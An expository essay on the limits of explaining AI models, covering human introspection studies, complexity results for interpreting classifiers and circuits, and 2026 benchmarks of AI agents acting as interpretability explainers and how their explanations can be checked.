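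People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by citing plausible causes, not by observing their own thinking.

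Critics have questioned how widely this applies. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during a task instead of explaining it afterwards. In 2014 Newell and Shanks suggested that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to each new pair that seemed no worse than the best so far. Position would then have affected the choice only through the order of the comparisons, so the shoppers may have been right about their reasons.

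These objections weaken the stocking study as evidence that people can't observe their own reasoning. They don't apply to the difficulty of defining "chair", because philosophers have had centuries to work on definitions and didn't need to observe a thought as it happened.

Human-level understanding isn't enough to translate every concept without loss, so McCluskey seems right to call that goal "possibly harder". People do much better at choosing what is relevant. Sarkar points out that an employee who was late can say that the bus didn't come, and this explanation serves its purpose without any deep examination of his mind.

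However, people might fail to explain themselves because they lack access to their brains, rather than because the task exceeds human ability. Researchers can read every parameter of a network and repeat any decision exactly. Sarkar accepts this but thinks the advantage is smaller than it seems, partly because the parameters may be at the wrong level of detail and partly because researchers can't read all the training data. He calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images, at 30 seconds each. Still, researchers can test a guess about a network thousands of times, whereas a person would get tired and remember earlier tests.

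### Questions that are easy to ask and slow to answer

Some short explanations are hard to find even when finding them takes no understanding of people. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies several questions about single decisions, including how to find the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse a decision and the fewest that guarantee it. Under the rule list for re-arrest, for example, being male and aged 18 to 20 guarantees a prediction of arrest.

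They compared three kinds of classifier with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches can rejoin), weighted sums and neural networks.

| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Quick | Very hard |
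| How many cases that share these facts would the classifier accept? | Quick | Very hard | Very hard |

"Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Hard" means that a quick method for the question would also give quick methods for thousands of famous problems. Nobody has found a quick method for any of those problems, and most theorists believe that none exists. They also believe that the "very hard" questions would still have no quick method even if we could answer the "hard" ones instantly.

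Reversing a decision is easier for a weighted sum than for a network. With a weighted sum, we rank the facts by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other answer, then change them in that order until the decision flips. In a network, changing two facts together may have an effect that neither change has alone, so this ranking can mislead us. If we have to change ten of 50 facts, there are about 10 billion sets of ten to choose from. The proof of hardness shows how to build networks in which finding the right set would solve a well-known graph problem.

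The table shows that small, tidy models are not always easier to explain. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret. If a weighted sum uses small whole numbers, counting the cases it accepts becomes quick, but counting remains very hard for networks with such numbers.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, obtained similar results for finding circuits. It is hard to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces a network's answer to one input, and very hard to find one that does so for every input. The search remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

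Researchers can find a less perfect circuit quickly by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining circuit gives the same answer as before for that input and needs the restored neuron to do so, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods mostly find such circuits, which would explain why their results are sometimes useful but often larger than necessary or wrong about other inputs.

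### What this means for trained networks

These results concern the worst case. If the theorists are right, no quick method can answer these questions for every possible network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. Engineers regularly solve large practical examples of problems that are hard in this sense. Adolfi and colleagues note that we can convert the search for a circuit that works on one input into one such problem, for which good software exists.

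Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They point to the inconsistent results of current methods, which could also mean that the methods are poor. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for measurable properties that determine how hard a class of models is to interpret in practice. They say they aren't defining interpretability, since most definitions depend on people.

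This kind of hardness has little to do with McCluskey's claim. A human-level AI would be no better than a person at trying 10 billion combinations, and an ordinary computer is better than both. Greater intelligence could help an explainer notice a shortcut for a particular network, but it couldn't produce a quick method for all networks if none exists.

### Whether people can understand whatever a network learns

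The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is mainly about what the audience can understand. Its strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak version is that they can understand most of it. People may use notes and other tools and take as long as they need, so the principle doesn't require an explanation to fit in working memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects a model's behaviour but people can't understand it however well someone explains it. *Jeong* isn't alien in this sense, since outsiders can learn it.

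Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can likewise understand any mind of a comparable class. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person with enough paper could carry out every step of a network's calculation without knowing what the network was for. The principle holds only if people can also understand the calculation, and nobody has proved anything of that kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for the principle and leave open how to define a comparable class of minds.

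Sarkar is much less optimistic. He argues that too much information overwhelms people, which limits how long an explanation can be, while models keep growing. At 12 bits per word, a 500-word explanation holds at most 6,000 bits. That is one bit of explanation for every 430,000 bits of parameters in Pythia 160M, and one for about every 11 million in Gemma-3-4B-IT. He concludes that explanations must leave out more and more, and may never keep up with the growth of models.

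But the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much there is to explain. The 22-billion-parameter network that usually classified by shape is probably easier to describe to people than the much smaller ResNet-50, at least in this respect, because its concepts are closer to human ones. An explanation of one decision can also leave out whatever didn't affect it.

AlphaZero's chess is better evidence for Sarkar's view, because even world champions only partly learned its concepts in the time they had. But neither side has shown what happens as models get more capable, and that may differ between playing chess and recognizing objects such as chairs.

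Sarkar adds that losing the race would matter less than it seems, because people can benefit from software that nobody has explained, and most uses are low-stakes. This argument is reasonable for a program that suggests films, but it wouldn't satisfy the man who was refused parole.

### AI systems as explainers

The reductions show that certain explainers would be as hard to build as a human-level AI. If somebody has already built a human-level AI and uses it as the explainer, this difficulty is no longer an objection. The remaining questions are how well it investigates other models and whether people can check its conclusions.

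*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents, language models that can plan and run experiments. The agents studied Gemma-2-9B-IT through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had to find the one feature out of 131,072 that best represented it. The agent could write its own test texts to rule out features that responded to the wrong thing. For example, it could write some texts in Portuguese and others in English about Portuguese.

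The best agents were nearly as good as human experts at finding features that responded selectively to a concept. The best agent's feature was more active on a text that expressed the concept than on one that didn't about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the experts' features. The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues used the features to change the model's behaviour. Strengthening the experts' features increased how strongly the model's answers expressed the concept by about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with only 1.3 for the best agent's features.

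Some of the experts' features came from public collections of features for steering models, which may have given the experts an advantage in that test. But Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their own measurements, even when they understood the concepts well enough to design sensible experiments.

Explanation usually starts with a part of the network and ends with a description of what it does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to do this for six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent ran about 14 tests on each part before describing it, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the researchers'. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and couldn't run any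 tests.

The apparent success was also hard to interpret because Claude could list the parts of one circuit, and their roles, from memory. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its test results. Its performance fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it was using the results at least partly. With less scrambling it did about as well as before, either because it remembered the answer or because the pattern was still detectable.

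The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current tools for examining a model's internals, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations), did not clearly help agents. Agents can sometimes succeed by observing only a model's behaviour.

The audience for an explanation might also be an AI. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop prediction models that other language models could understand. A language model read a printout of each prediction model and answered questions about how it would behave. The agent kept improving both the scores on these questions and the accuracy of the predictions. Explanations written for an AI don't have to fit into human working memory, but if people have to rely on the conclusions, somebody still has to explain those to them.

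### Who can check the explainer

Haklay and colleagues found problems with grading agents' explanations against those of human experts. Earlier researchers had described one component of a circuit as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). In 150 new passages, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the component more accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the researchers.

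Using another AI as the judge is cheaper, but it may share the explainer's errors. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the published account of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. If that account were wrong, the explainer and the judge could both repeat the mistake, and their agreement would seem to confirm it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no judge. If two parts of a network do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change what the network does. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well an explainer had grouped parts that do the same job. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent had found some real structure, but usually less than the experts. The test can't show whether the agent's descriptions were true,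 since a correctly chosen group could still have the wrong label.

The complexity results suggest which claims people could check without being as capable as the explainer. Suppose an AI claims that 12 particular neurons are enough to produce a given answer to a given input. Finding those neurons may have been extremely hard, but anyone can check the claim by running just those neurons once on that input.

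It is harder to check a claim that three facts about a prisoner guarantee refusal, whatever else is true of him. One exception would refute the claim, but 40 other yes-or-no facts give about a trillion cases to try. A trustworthy explainer might supply a proof, but if most theorists are right, some true claims of this kind have no proof short enough to be practical.

A claim about what a model intends is even harder to check, because there is no agreed test for it. False claims in the output of natural language autoencoders were easiest to catch when they were about a text that someone could read.

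### Whether only the last ability is missing

McCluskey thought that only the understanding of people's intentions was both missing from the models of 2017 and possibly important for human-level AI. He reserved this ability for the last goal, and he seems right that tidy notation and brevity don't require it. But at least two other goals involve it. Choosing what is relevant often requires it, as he implies in his essay when he attributes people's sense of relevance to their models of what others intend. The reduction for translation also depends on a checker that knows what people mean by words like "comfort".

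AI systems no longer clearly lack human-level understanding. Current language models can discuss at length what a parole board might want from a risk score and how arrest records could mislead it, which no classifier of 2017 could do. They aren't necessarily reliable judges of what a particular board wants, but if they fail as explainers, a general lack of such understanding is now a less likely reason.

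The agents tested in 2026 misread evidence about the network itself, a problem that wasn't on McCluskey's list. An AI could understand perfectly that the board cares about crimes rather than arrests and still pick the wrong unit when asked which one responds to arrests.
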